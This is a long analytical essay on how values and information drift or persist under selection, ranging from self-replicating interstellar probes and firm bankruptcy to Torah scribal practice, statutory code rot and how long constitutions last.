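A lineage at the frontier dies out if G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, stays below 1. If G is above 1, the lineage could launch sooner or aim further, accept heavier losses, and still survive. Lineages that do this pull ahead and become the new frontier, until the colonists left at the edge are those who travel as fast as they can while keeping G at 1. Such a colony might launch a million seeds, of which one founds another colony. Colonists who keep resources back for art, comfort or the welfare of their members fall behind.

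Hanson states that this result requires colonists' values to differ or be able to change, and colonies to be free to act on them. It also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first to arrive takes possession, and that expansion continues long enough for the fastest to pull ahead. If every colony had the same accurately copied aims, there would be no faster type to select. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His frontier argument therefore supports the inescapability claim only for a civilisation that fails to coordinate or to copy its aims reliably before it spreads.

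The length of each journey also affects selection. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations in which to act, while settlement by long-range probes involves few. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of five light years takes 20,000 generations, over which even a 1 per cent advantage per generation would be overwhelming. With hops of 5,000 light years, the crossing takes only 20 generations, and the same advantage increases a type's relative numbers by 22 per cent.

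Colonists with other aims could also expand as fast as anyone and wait to pursue those aims until the frontier had moved on. A record of the founders' wishes need not weigh much. If it slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Selection for speed would then have almost no effect on the founders' ultimate aims. But the plan works only if colonists reliably switch from expansion to the founders' aims, and a lineage that failed to switch would keep expanding.

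### Probes that deteriorate as they multiply

Hanson's model assumes that technology stays the same from one colony to the next. Kowald argues that a probe's hardware could deteriorate over the generations even if every bit of its software remained intact. A slightly inaccurate machine tool makes slightly worse tools, which make still worse ones. He proposes that this could explain why nobody has found an alien probe in our solar system, although self-copying probes could in theory have spread across the galaxy long ago.

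He illustrates the idea with a toy model. After n generations, the fraction of the original function that remains is

S(n) = qⁿ

and the time needed to build a copy, in years, is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the fraction of function that survives each copying, and S_d is the level at which replication stops. The constant k sets the overall speed. Kowald chooses q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, so each generation loses 5 per cent of the remaining function and the first copy takes 500 years.

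| Generation | Function remaining | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | Replication fails |

Most of the delay comes near the end, as S(n) approaches S_d and the denominator shrinks towards zero. If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, each journey takes another 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in about 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. Expansion stops near 225 light years, a distance that perfect probes would cover in 45,000 years.

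The model assumes that q is below 1 and that nothing restores the lost function, so it cannot show that deterioration is inevitable. Under these assumptions the probes eventually fail, and raising q to 0.999 only postpones the failure to about generation 2,300, when they would be some 11,500 light years from home. Kowald accepts that a sufficiently accurate probe could replicate indefinitely, but argues that nobody would have a reason to build one.

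### Would anyone build an accurate probe?

Kowald's reasons are economic. Distant stars matter less to a civilisation than near ones, as military threats and as objects of study, and news from them takes millennia to arrive. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most, even without ageing, and prefer results within their own lifetimes. Greater accuracy means inspecting more, rejecting more parts and building more elaborate machinery, which delays the first copies. Designers in a hurry would therefore settle for an accuracy too low to sustain replication indefinitely.

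This reasoning can be tested with Kowald's own model, in which a probe takes 500 years to build. Suppose an accurate probe takes longer to build but never deteriorates. It arrives before the deteriorating probes over the first 25 light years if accuracy adds less than 13 per cent to the building time. It can take 90 per cent longer to build and still arrive first over 100 light years, and six times as long over 200 light years.

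Even the first 25 light years take more than 5,000 years, so Kowald's conclusion is reasonable for builders who care only about the next few millennia and find that accuracy takes a lot of resources, but he doesn't estimate how much it would take. His argument also assumes that builders have this short horizon, which a civilisation trying to preserve its values for a million years would, by definition, not have. To explain why no probe has reached us, the argument must hold for every civilisation that was able to send one, since a single patient builder would be enough to get a probe here.

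Competition among probes could also favour accuracy. Suppose one lineage uses Kowald's deteriorating design and another uses an accurate design that takes 900 years to copy. The deteriorating lineage leads at first, but the accurate one overtakes it about 95 light years from home and has no rival beyond 225 light years. Over a long enough distance, selection for speed therefore also favours accurate copying. It does not favour good aims, because an accurate probe preserves whatever aims its builders gave it.

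### Measuring parts against physical standards

A probe can check its parts against the original specification instead of its parent's parts. In Kowald's model, if this inspection restores a tenth of all the missing function in each generation, function settles at about 69 per cent and building time at about 720 years, however many generations pass. If inspection restores only 1 per cent, function settles at 17 per cent and a copy takes more than 6,000 years to build, but replication never stops.

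This works only if the measuring instruments stay accurate, and the probe has to build those too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on self-replicating spacecraft, describes a parent probe whose length sensor reads 1 per cent high. If the parent uses it to calibrate its offspring's sensor, the offspring inherits the error and accepts wrongly sized parts as correct. Comparing the two sensors would not reveal the error, because both read 1 per cent high.

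The essay's remedy is to calibrate instruments against physical constants, such as the wavelengths of light that atoms emit, the spacing of atoms in a crystal and the speed of light. These are the same in every star system and are not copied from one machine to the next. Humans already define the metre by the speed of light. A probe would still have to build an instrument to read the standard, but a faulty instrument could no longer change the standard itself.

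Sudden faults, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, need a different remedy. Voting among redundant copies can correct them, but the voting circuits may also be vulnerable. The essay cites a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante of reprogrammable chips that ran three copies of each circuit. Radiation could corrupt the memory that defined the circuits, and up to 13 per cent of these upsets escaped correction. The proofs about Toom's grid exclude this kind of noise, which alters the correcting rule itself.

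The essay uses Eigen's formula to estimate how accurate a probe would have to be. If a probe has a million independently specified properties and a working probe has a twofold advantage, the lineage can tolerate about 0.7 errors per probe in each generation. This is a rough guide at best, because both inputs are guesses and the formula gives the error rate that selection can withstand, whereas a probe could find and repair errors before launch. The essay also describes a scheme of Merkle's in which a factory tests small modules before combining them into larger ones. The scheme tolerates a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more, because the factory replaces bad modules at each stage.

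The essay nevertheless suggests selection as one remedy, with only probes that pass a full set of tests allowed to replicate. As with the repair rule in Gács's colonies, the designers fix the standard in advance, and copying faster does not help a probe pass. The tests then become the weak point, because a lineage that skips them builds copies faster, at least for a while, and may spread before its errors hinder it.

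Physical standards would help a probe keep its hardware sound, since it could check a gear against a wavelength of light. They would not directly help it preserve its founders' values, because nothing in nature records what the founders wanted. The probe would have to keep their wishes as stored text and interpret that text correctly.

### Engineering doubts

Hanson and Kowald both assume that a probe can copy itself. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, thinks this may be the hardest part. On Earth, the methods that separate useful elements from rock depend on gravity, water or air. Producing metal requires furnaces with heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-replicating factory could make about 90 to 96 per cent of its components, but Marinko points out that the remainder includes the most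 difficult ones, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Even ordinary wire insulation usually comes from the petrochemical industry.

A probe must also work when it arrives. The Voyager spacecraft have lasted about 50 years only by relying on spare systems and switching instruments off. In Kowald's model, every journey takes ten times as long. Over such periods, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and the repair systems deteriorate too. Marinko concludes that physics does not rule out self-replicating probes, but they may be unable to rebuild their industrial base faster than it decays.

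Readers of Marinko's article offer partial answers: some asteroids consist largely of nickel and iron, a rotating factory could supply artificial gravity, and certain meteorites contain 3 to 5 per cent organic material. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, is much more optimistic. His group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print neural-network circuits from similar materials, and he expects these materials to be available in every star system. These are important components, but not the complete production process Marinko asks for, with every step worked out and no supplies from Earth. Living organisms prove that complete self-copying is possible, though selection has maintained their machinery.

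One reader proposes a factory ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot replicate. These probes would spread more slowly than self-copying ones, but the design avoids the long chain of copies that the deterioration Kowald describes and the selection Hanson describes both depend on. The ship would still age, so its builders would have to replace it or find a way to maintain it.

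Incomplete self-sufficiency could be useful because it would let a civilisation withhold supplies from a lineage whose values had drifted. A probe that cannot make its own semiconductors needs deliveries from home, much as the nanodevices in the Foresight guidelines need artificial vitamins. This control would be slow over interstellar distances. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a shipment takes 500 years to reach a star five light years away, so the suppliers would have to keep their own values stable for centuries to correct drift in a distant lineage.

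## Firms that plan internally and can go bankrupt

A civilisation that stops sending semiconductors to a drifting colony can make the colony fail without knowing what went wrong there. Customers can similarly make a firm fail while knowing little about how it makes decisions. If they stop buying, it runs out of money, whatever its managers think of their own performance.

Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* starts from an old puzzle about why firms plan internally when economists credit competitive markets with allocating resources well. Managers give orders, and software plans deliveries by solving problems with millions of variables. Branwen explains this by treating the firm and the market as two levels of one process. Planning and learning within the firm work fast, but they optimise for proxies, such as a website's daily user count, that may be a poor guide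 to what the firm needs. Bankruptcy is a slower check from the market that depends on whether the firm actually makes money.

### One bit for billions of decisions

Bankruptcy is a crude test because a firm's owners learn only one bit, whether the firm survived, about billions of decisions. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a billion ways, and each bit can at best halve the number of remaining combinations. Finding the one good combination would therefore require observing whether at least thirty firms survive, and far more in practice, because wars, regulations and accidents also ruin firms.

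Methods that trace results back to particular decisions learn much faster than methods that use only the final result. Branwen compares programs that learn to play video games. Some learn by a kind of evolution. Thousands of slightly different versions play, and only their final scores shape the next version. Programs that also adjust their individual decisions after each win or loss need only a third to a tenth as much play. A program that builds a model of its task and plans with it can do better still. One such program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods can struggle after 10,000. However, the calculations this program needs become too heavy for much harder problems.

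A fast learner can also learn the wrong thing. Branwen describes a DeepMind experiment in which 30 software agents learned to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake. Each agent learned from points it earned during a match, but an agent can collect many points and still lose. After each set of matches, the researchers therefore replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of agents that won more often. The alterations changed the weight each copy gave to different kinds of points, so this slower selection process corrected the point system while the agents still did most of their learning within matches.

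Bankruptcy puts a similar limit on a firm's mistakes. A firm with reserves of $50 million that loses $5 million a year attracting visitors who never buy anything can continue for at most ten years. Larger reserves extend the limit, and a company as large as Sears can take decades to fail. A rich civilisation could pursue a bad proxy for even longer. Branwen thinks better planning can and should reduce reliance on slow tests like bankruptcy, but he advises against removing them while planning can still settle on the wrong target.

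### Why firms hardly evolve

Firms vary and the market eliminates some of them, but Branwen argues that they do not evolve much because they cannot copy themselves. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, while a company that sets up a subsidiary may produce something quite unlike itself. If firms did reproduce faithfully, the descendants of one very well-run company might have taken over every industry by now. Instead, successful companies grow sluggish and struggle to preserve their culture, let alone pass it on.

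Yudkowsky makes the same point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, who cannot divide in two. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. If each spin-off keeps half of whatever made its parent unusual, about 6 per cent is left after four generations. Yudkowsky therefore credits the complicated features of companies to the people who designed them. In his terms, human designers supply changes worth a thousand bits at a time, and whether the company went bankrupt adds a few more.

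One of his readers objected that a good idea can spread without any company reproducing, because other companies can imitate it. Another answered that few American manufacturers had taken up statistical quality control, despite efforts to introduce it since the 1930s. Official figures suggest that imitation is slow. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) compares plants within each of 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. Better equipment accounts for part of the gap, but the stronger plant still produced about 1.7 times as much from the same inputs, up from 1.6. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, who helped to develop these statistics, note that earlier research also found large and persistent differences between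 businesses in the same narrow industry.

Branwen expects this to change if companies gradually turn into software. Companies that could copy themselves exactly, which present ones cannot do, might evolve rapidly.

### How severely the market tests firms

Most businesses do not last long. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 79.6 per cent of the American business establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating after one year, 50.6 per cent after five years, and 34.7 per cent after ten. The annual closure rate fell from about 20 per cent in the first year to about 8 per cent of the remaining establishments in the tenth. Sherwood News (2025) reports that roughly one new business in five reaches its twentieth year and 13 per cent reach their thirtieth. Many weak businesses evidently close early, though the survivors may also have learned something.

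Among larger companies, age offers no such protection. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Half of them disappeared within about ten years, and an old company was roughly as likely to disappear in a given year as a young one. At a constant death rate of 10 per cent a year, only a few companies in a billion would reach the age of 200. Some have, especially in Japan and Europe, so the rate cannot be the same everywhere. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi lasted from AD 578 until it went into liquidation in 2006.

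A company's disappearance is also ambiguous, which makes Branwen's single bit hard to interpret even when it arrives. Daepp and colleagues attribute 45.1 per cent of disappearances to mergers and acquisitions, 4.5 per cent to bankruptcy and 3.5 per cent to liquidation. Other firms may buy a company because it is failing or because it has done well, and part of its organisation often continues under the new owner.

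Bankruptcy may also have become a weaker test of firms, just as Hanson says selection among cultures has weakened. *On the Mortality of Companies* finds that survival rates for new businesses fell more steeply between 1947 and 1954 than they did for businesses started from 1994 onwards. The figures for the two periods come from different sources, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Markets could also select for efficient firms without bankruptcies, if those firms grew at the expense of others. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, looked for this in French, German, British and American manufacturing. Productive firms grew only slightly faster than unproductive ones, and industries became more productive mainly because firms improved internally. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. *Corporate performances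 and market selection* (2010) reports a similar pattern in Italy and France, where efficient firms earned persistently higher profits but hardly grew faster.

Selection among firms may be stronger than it appears. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson point out in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* that researchers usually measure productivity by revenue, which mixes a firm's technical efficiency with the demand for its products. Efficient producers tend to charge lower prices, so the two effects partly hide each other. When they measured the two separately, each affected survival more than earlier work had suggested. An inefficient firm can still last if enough people want what it sells.

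In business, then, most improvement seems to come from people who notice problems and fix them, with selection as a backstop. That counts against the strongest form of the indispensability claim, which is that all adaptation must come from selection. It doesn't settle whether firms would keep improving internally if none could fail.

### Selection without a population

A civilisation might avoid the deaths and still adapt. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can build complex adaptations in a single entity that has no rivals and never reproduces. He describes the entity by a set of features and calls their values at any moment its state. His recipe has three conditions:

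1. The features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states persist longer than others.
3. The features do not vary so fast that the entity loses its gains before it can build on them.

Arthur gives the example of a single combination lock with 23 wheels, each of which can show any of 26 letters. Somebody who spins all the wheels once a second and starts afresh each time would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the right combination. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, the job takes about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right one at a time in a fixed order. If they can come right in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

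Adding competitors helps much less than keeping partial successes. A billion random guesses can be expected to find a combination only about six letters long. If a billion people each made a billion guesses, they could expect to find one about twelve letters long.

Pando, a quaking aspen grove of about 40 hectares whose trunks all grow from the same root system, is an example. New trunks come up in varying places, which meets the first condition, and those in good soil or out of reach of grazing animals last longer, which meets the second. A new trunk appears within 30 to 40 metres of an existing one, so a dense patch on good ground tends to renew itself. If trunks could come up anywhere in the grove, a patch's success would not make new trunks more likely to grow there. Over thousands of years, the grove's shape comes to fit the land, although Pando has no population of rival groves and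 leaves no daughter groves.

A single village could adapt its grain store in the same way. Suppose the villagers change the store's size more or less at random after every hungry winter and otherwise leave it alone. A size lasts only if it feeds everyone, so the village ends up with a suitable store without any village having to starve to death.

If Arthur is right, a society that tries out policies and abandons those that fail still relies on selection, but among policies rather than peoples. Whether the indispensability claim is then correct depends on how selection is defined. If the claim is that some societies must die out so that others can show what works, Pando and the village are counterexamples. If selection includes any process in which random changes occur and the lasting ones accumulate, the claim is more plausible but much less alarming, because no one has to die.

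Arthur does not count all adaptation as cumulative selection. He points out that people do not learn French by talking gibberish to French speakers until somebody replies. He also excludes deliberate planning, because planners, like language learners, do not choose at random. His inclusion of neural networks is harder to accept. Software calculates which direction to change a network's settings, and chance enters mainly through the choice of training examples, so training resembles planning at least as much as it resembles random variation.

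His recipe also has two drawbacks as a safeguard for values. First, a state can last without being good. Arthur discusses an imaginary planet where only black daisies grow. They absorb sunlight and warm the planet past their ideal temperature until the heat stops them spreading, and the planet then stays too hot. A law against criticising the grain store might likewise last through many hungry winters. Second, Arthur assumes that the entity does not die out during its trials, but a village that tries too small a store just before a long famine does not survive to try again.

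### When severe selection rewards luck

Branwen calls bankruptcy an uncheatable ground truth. A firm that has run out of money cannot argue otherwise, but survival still depends partly on luck, and harsher selection can make the problem worse. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simple model. In each generation of N individuals, the K best performers become the parents of the next generation. Performance is inherited quality plus luck. Children inherit their parent's quality, with small random changes, but not the luck.

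Reducing K speeds up the improvement in quality at first, but reducing it past a threshold slows the improvement down. The cut-off is then so high that nobody reaches it without extraordinary luck. The few individuals of the highest quality mostly have ordinary luck, so they miss the cut-off.

The threshold depends on how widely luck varies compared with the inherited changes. If luck varies n times as widely, and n is a whole number, the formula that Talyigás and colleagues derive simplifies to

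best K = N^((n − 1)/(n + 1))

For a population of one million, this gives:

| Spread of luck relative to inherited changes | Number of parents that gives the fastest improvement |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 100 |
| 3 times | 1,000 |
| 10 times | about 81,000 |

These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for infinitely large populations. If luck varies less than the inherited changes do, there is no threshold and the harshest selection works best. Past the threshold, the population also loses variety. Talyigás and colleagues estimate that two random members then share an ancestor only about n generations back, however large the population is.

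Ordinary business failure looks mild by this standard. If about a third of new businesses last ten years, and a decade counts as one round of selection, luck would have to vary about 25 times as widely as inherited quality before this failure rate did any harm. Market selection is limited more by how poorly firms' qualities are inherited than by how many firms fail.

The danger is greater when a single winner takes over. If one culture out of hundreds of thousands comes to dominate the world, it may have succeeded more through luck than through its values. Branwen gives the example of some peoples in the Americas who learned to process maize and cassava to make them nourishing and safe. Their methods were better than their neighbours', but pandemics and conquest then killed enormous numbers of these peoples. Anyone who judged customs by whether the people who practised them survived would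 have considered these methods failures.

Survival is therefore a sound guide on average over many trials, and a poor one in any single trial.

### A civilisation with no outside market

An economy can tolerate bankruptcy because each firm is small. When one closes, its competitors serve its customers and hire its workers. Branwen gives the Soviet Union as an example of an economy without the test of bankruptcy, but even its people could learn what they were missing from other economies. A single world civilisation would have no competitors to learn from or to take over if it failed.

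A civilisation also could not risk many trials. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep its annual risk of collapse below about seven in ten million, whereas the companies that Daepp and colleagues studied faced an annual risk of roughly seven in a hundred. A civilisation that safe would almost never receive the one bit of information that collapse provides, and nobody would be left to use it.

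Smaller parts of the civilisation could still fail while the whole survives, as trunks do in Pando. Firms could go bankrupt and towns could abandon bad policies. But such failures cannot test a value that all the parts share. The civilisation could deliberately keep communities with different values, but they would then compete again, and that competition would reshape their values to suit growth.

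In Branwen's account, pain makes an animal respond to damage long before the damage kills it, and it works largely because the animal cannot switch it off. Branwen cites attempts to make gloves and socks that would warn people whom leprosy or diabetes had left unable to feel pain. The wearers ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some wearers turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it on again.

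A civilisation would need warnings of this kind about its values, and its leaders would be similarly tempted to disable them. Hanson's proposals for governing through markets are one attempt to provide such warnings. Animals evolved to feel pain because many that lacked it, or felt too little of it, died. A civilisation with no predecessors of its own kind would have to work out which signals to heed before it had seen any case of the failure it was trying to avoid.

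## Scriptures, dictionaries and legal codes

A civilisation that may not notice when its values go wrong could write them down and forbid anyone to change the words. Jewish scribes have treated the Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, this way for about two thousand years and still copy it by hand.

Jewish scribal rules assume that copyists make mistakes. *Proofreading* (2012), an essay by a scribe, explains that one mistake makes an entire scroll unfit for use until someone corrects it, since errors would otherwise build up from copy to copy. Scribes also may not write from memory. Posen Library's *Torah from Memory* reproduces a story from the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and debate, in which Rabbi Hisda finds a colleague writing scrolls he knows by heart. Hisda tells him that nobody may write even a single letter without a written text to copy from.

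All Daf's *Menachos Daf 30* summarises a ruling that scribes may repair a scroll with three mistakes in each column, but must put one with four into storage. A scroll with four can still be repaired if a single column is flawless and most of the rest is sound.

Correction also needs a reference text. Rabbinic tradition describes paid correctors in Jerusalem and a master copy in the Temple. In *The Scribes of Proto-MT and Their Practices*, the biblical scholar Emanuel Tov (2017) warns that the master copy may not be historical. He still thinks something like it must have existed, because scrolls from different places could not otherwise have agreed so closely.

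### Counting the letters

According to the Talmud, the early scribes counted every letter of the Torah and found that the middle one is in a word for "belly" in Leviticus 11. A letter count works like the checksum on a nanodevice's blueprint. It shows that a letter is missing but not where, and it does not detect when one letter replaces another. Knowing the middle letter narrows the search, because a scribe can count each half separately.

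The surviving counts are too inaccurate to have worked as a check on copying. In *On the Number of Verses, Words and Letters in the Bible*, Cohen finds that the letter marked as the middle is about 4,800 letters from the true middle of today's text. One early handbook gives a total of 400,945 letters, when the real figure is about 305,000. Differences between scrolls are too small to explain such discrepancies, and Cohen concludes that the early scribes miscounted. Later scholars recounted the verses and chose a new middle verse, but they copied the old middle letter without repeating the tedious search for it.

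The Masoretes, a group of scholars, gave the text more practical protection by filling the margins of Bible manuscripts with notes on how to write particular words, as Marcus explains in *Introduction to the Masorah*. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *The Masoretes at Work* dates their system to the late first millennium AD and illustrates it with examples from the Leningrad Codex, a medieval manuscript often used as a standard.

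Medieval scrolls still differed, mostly in vowel letters that a Hebrew writer can often include or leave out without changing the word. Errors had accumulated where neither readers nor listeners were likely to notice them. In the Talmud, Rabbi Joseph already admits that his generation lacks the early scribes' expertise in these spellings. The Spanish rabbi Meir HaLevi later collected the oldest and most reliable manuscripts he could find and followed the majority wherever they differed. Cohen says that today's Torahs contain HaLevi's text with some later corrections. HaLevi's method would not have corrected a mistake that all the manuscripts had inherited from a common ancestor.

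### What the Dead Sea Scrolls show

The Dead Sea Scrolls include biblical manuscripts about a thousand years older than the Leningrad Codex, so comparing the two shows how accurately copyists preserved the text. In *The Biblical DSS as Representing Variety in Judaism and Early Christianity*, Tov finds that the closest scrolls differ from the codex in at most 2 per cent of their words. Medieval manuscripts differ from one another by the same amount. A second group of scrolls, less close to the codex, differs in up to 10 per cent of its words, with changes to spelling and to small points of content and language.

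Seales, Parker and colleagues (2016), in *From damage to discovery via virtual unwrapping*, used X-ray scans to read a charred scroll of Leviticus from the synagogue at En-Gedi without unrolling it. Radiocarbon tests date the scroll to the third or fourth century AD, and the deciphered consonants match the medieval text exactly. But the readable part contains a few hundred words at most. If the two texts differed in 1 per cent of their words, a passage of that length would typically contain only two or three discrepancies and might contain none.

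Other copyists took far more liberty. The Great Isaiah Scroll dates from about 125 to 100 BC. Its critical edition lists more than 2,600 variants, according to Biblical Archaeology Review's *Insertions in the Great Isaiah Scroll*. Many are minor, but Goncalves (1992), in *The Isaiah Scroll*, notes that the scribe modernised the language and sometimes changed the text to fit an interpretation of it.

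The standard text also contains changes. Most Bibles include the lament "surely the people are grass" in Isaiah 40, but the original scribe of the Great Isaiah Scroll and the ancient Greek translator did not. A later scribe inserted it, and copyists who refused to change anything then preserved it. Tov thinks that each biblical book changed constantly for a period before scribes began to copy it with extreme care. From then on, they reproduced old mistakes as faithfully as everything else. *Precise Transmission of Inconsistent Spelling* (Tov, 2017) gives the example of a verb in Numbers 11 that still lacks one of its usual letters.

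Correction was probably not the only reason one version became standard. Tov shows that different Jewish communities used different versions at the same time. The settlement at Qumran, whose caves held the Great Isaiah Scroll, ended around AD 68, while rabbinic circles that used the stricter text survived the wars with Rome. That text may therefore have prevailed partly because its users survived, and scribes then kept it from drifting.

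### The law of the rebellious son

Copying scripture accurately did not settle what it required. Deuteronomy 21 requires the parents of a stubborn and rebellious son, a glutton and a drunkard, to bring him before the elders, and requires the men of the town to stone him to death.

The Mishnah, a compilation of rabbinic law from about AD 200, sets conditions on Deuteronomy's command to stone a rebellious son. The son must have only just passed puberty. He must have stolen from his father, eaten a set amount of meat and drunk a set amount of wine. Both parents must want the trial, and neither may lack a hand or be mute, because in Deuteronomy they take hold of him and speak to the elders. In the Talmud, Rabbi Judah adds that the parents must have identical voices, because they complain that he ignores "our voice", and that they must therefore also have the same looks and height. Another opinion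 in the Talmud is that no such son has ever existed or ever will, and that the law is there for people to study. Rabbi Jonathan disagreed and said that he had sat on the grave of one.

Here the exact wording made reinterpretation easier, because almost every word could supply another condition. Whether the change was value drift depends on why the rabbis made it. If they reinterpreted the passage because they judged the penalty unjust, most people today would think they had a good reason. But a scribe comparing the passage with a master copy would not have detected the change, because the wording stayed the same.

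### Grammars, standards and the will to keep them

In *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?*, Hanson argues that a sacred text resists change for longer if the text and its accepted interpretations are explicit, and if its concepts are concrete and hold up when society changes. The law of the rebellious son only partly fits this argument. The law was concrete and its interpretations became very explicit, but those interpretations established a much milder law than the one in Deuteronomy.

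Hanson extends the argument to secular systems such as standard part sizes, accounting methods, programming languages and software libraries, which have all locked in ways of working. He also says that English changed much more between Shakespeare's *The Tempest* (1611) and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) than it has since, though the two periods are about equally long. He credits the slowdown to formal grammars and dictionaries, which people could cite against anyone who used words differently.

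The timing only loosely supports the idea that dictionaries stabilised English. English speakers had largely dropped "thou" and verb forms such as "goeth" from everyday speech by about 1700, half a century before Samuel Johnson published his dictionary. Printing and schooling also spread a common standard. Moreover, grammar and spelling have been far more stable than the values that words express. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, a clergyman praises his patroness for her "condescension", meaning her gracious manner towards people of lower rank. Dictionaries have preserved the spelling, but the word is now usually a reproach because few readers share the view of rank that made it a compliment.

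Hanson believes people could build much stronger systems by writing explicit norms into language and law, and by using surveillance and AI to measure things like the emotions people express. He concedes that these systems might rot, as law does, but thinks designers could limit this by keeping them simple and robust. He thinks the main obstacle is still a lack of will, since modern cultures have rejected many sacred texts and reinterpreted their constitutions liberally.

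The ancient scrolls support Hanson's view that motive matters. *'Holy' and 'Unholy' Texts of Hebrew Scripture* (2025) reports that scribes at Qumran and related sites used the same practices for scripture as for other writings. The tradition behind the medieval text was an exception because its scribes had a theological reason to change nothing. But the wish to preserve is also a value, and can drift like any other. One of Hanson's readers, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, also objects that an adaptive culture needs some room for new ideas and a way to test them.

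### A code that nobody maintains

Legislatures preserve the wording of old laws very well, often by neglect, so provisions that no longer do their job can pile up even if the legislature never passes a bad law. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) studies these provisions. Some have lost their legal force because a court or a higher law has overridden them. Others remain valid but go unenforced, regulate something that no longer happens, or have become so numerous that no agency can keep track of them.

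New York's Education Law, for example, still requires a report on disciplinary action against "subversive" teachers, under a Cold War scheme that the Supreme Court struck down in 1967. The Federal Reserve still reports every year on a dollar-coin programme that had ended by 2016, and has been asking Congress to abolish the report since 2012.

Ho and colleagues blame incentives, because voters reward politicians for passing new laws but rarely notice when they maintain old ones, and no institution is responsible for finding obsolete provisions. The work is also enormous, since the US Code alone has about 33 million words. After California reorganised its courts in the late 1990s, the legislature gave a commission until January 2002 to identify the statutes that the change had made obsolete. The commission was still working on this in 2022, when it published the ninth part of its recommendations.

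To search whole codes, the researchers built an AI system called STARA. It combines each provision with the definitions, cross-references and headings that affect its meaning, and a language model then checks whether the provision fits the user's description. They tried it on San Francisco's codes and resolutions, which contain 16 million words. The city attorney's office had a list of 113 public commissions, and STARA found all of them and more than thirty others.

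The team next looked for every rule that makes a city department write a report:

| Reporting requirements in San Francisco | Number |
|---|---|
| Found in the search | 528 |
| Open to amendment by the city's legislators | 488 |
| Deleted or consolidated in July 2026 | 174 |
| Left alone | 354 |

City lawyers and departments reviewed each candidate, and elected supervisors had some reports reinstated before passing the ordinance by seven votes to four. The city removed or merged a third of its reporting rules, but this does not mean that a third of its laws were obsolete. The team chose reports partly because a city can usually drop one without disturbing other provisions, and some of the merged reports still contained useful information.

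The planning department provided more direct evidence of decay. It was failing to produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. One report it did produce overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40 per cent, and apparently no reader noticed.

Maintenance can introduce errors too. In 1874 Congress replaced all earlier federal statutes with one revised text, and mistakes in it immediately changed the law. A corrected edition followed in 1878, and Congress has never again enacted a complete revision. Ho and colleagues propose commissions that would assemble packages of repairs for Congress to accept or reject without amendment. Such a commission would be dedicated to correcting the law, but it would still depend on legislators' willingness to use it.

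### How long constitutions last

Constitutions usually have a formal amendment procedure, but *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of those written since 1789 lasted no more than nineteen years. Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, as do more detailed ones. Amendment lets a country correct one part without replacing the whole, as scribes do with a faulty scroll.

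Formal rules for amending a text may matter less than they seem to. In a 2015 article, Ginsburg and Melton argued that how often a country amends its constitution is better explained by its habits of amendment than by the difficulty of the procedure. The US Constitution is very hard to amend and has had only 27 amendments, yet it has lasted more than two centuries, with courts doing much of the adapting. The Torah has no amendment procedure, and rabbis adapted it by interpretation.

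A constitution's age is a poor measure of how stable a country's values are, because amendments can replace most of an old constitution and a new one can repeat much of its predecessor.

### Why mathematics and grammar decay less than law

Simplicity, which Hanson recommends, explains little of the difference. The duty to report on the dollar coin was a short instruction in a 2005 law, but it became pointless soon after the Treasury stopped minting the coins for circulation in 2011. A full description of English grammar, by contrast, takes well over a thousand pages. Detailed constitutions also tend to outlast brief ones. Complexity mainly makes rot harder to remove, as California's commission found.

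A clear error signal helps more. Listeners notice an ungrammatical sentence at once, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas a city department can stop filing a report without anyone complaining. But a signal is useless unless someone has a reason to act on it. People who break the rules of grammar have such a reason, because others soon misunderstand or correct them. Congress has known for more than a decade that the coin report is pointless, but legislators lose almost nothing by leaving an obsolete law in place.

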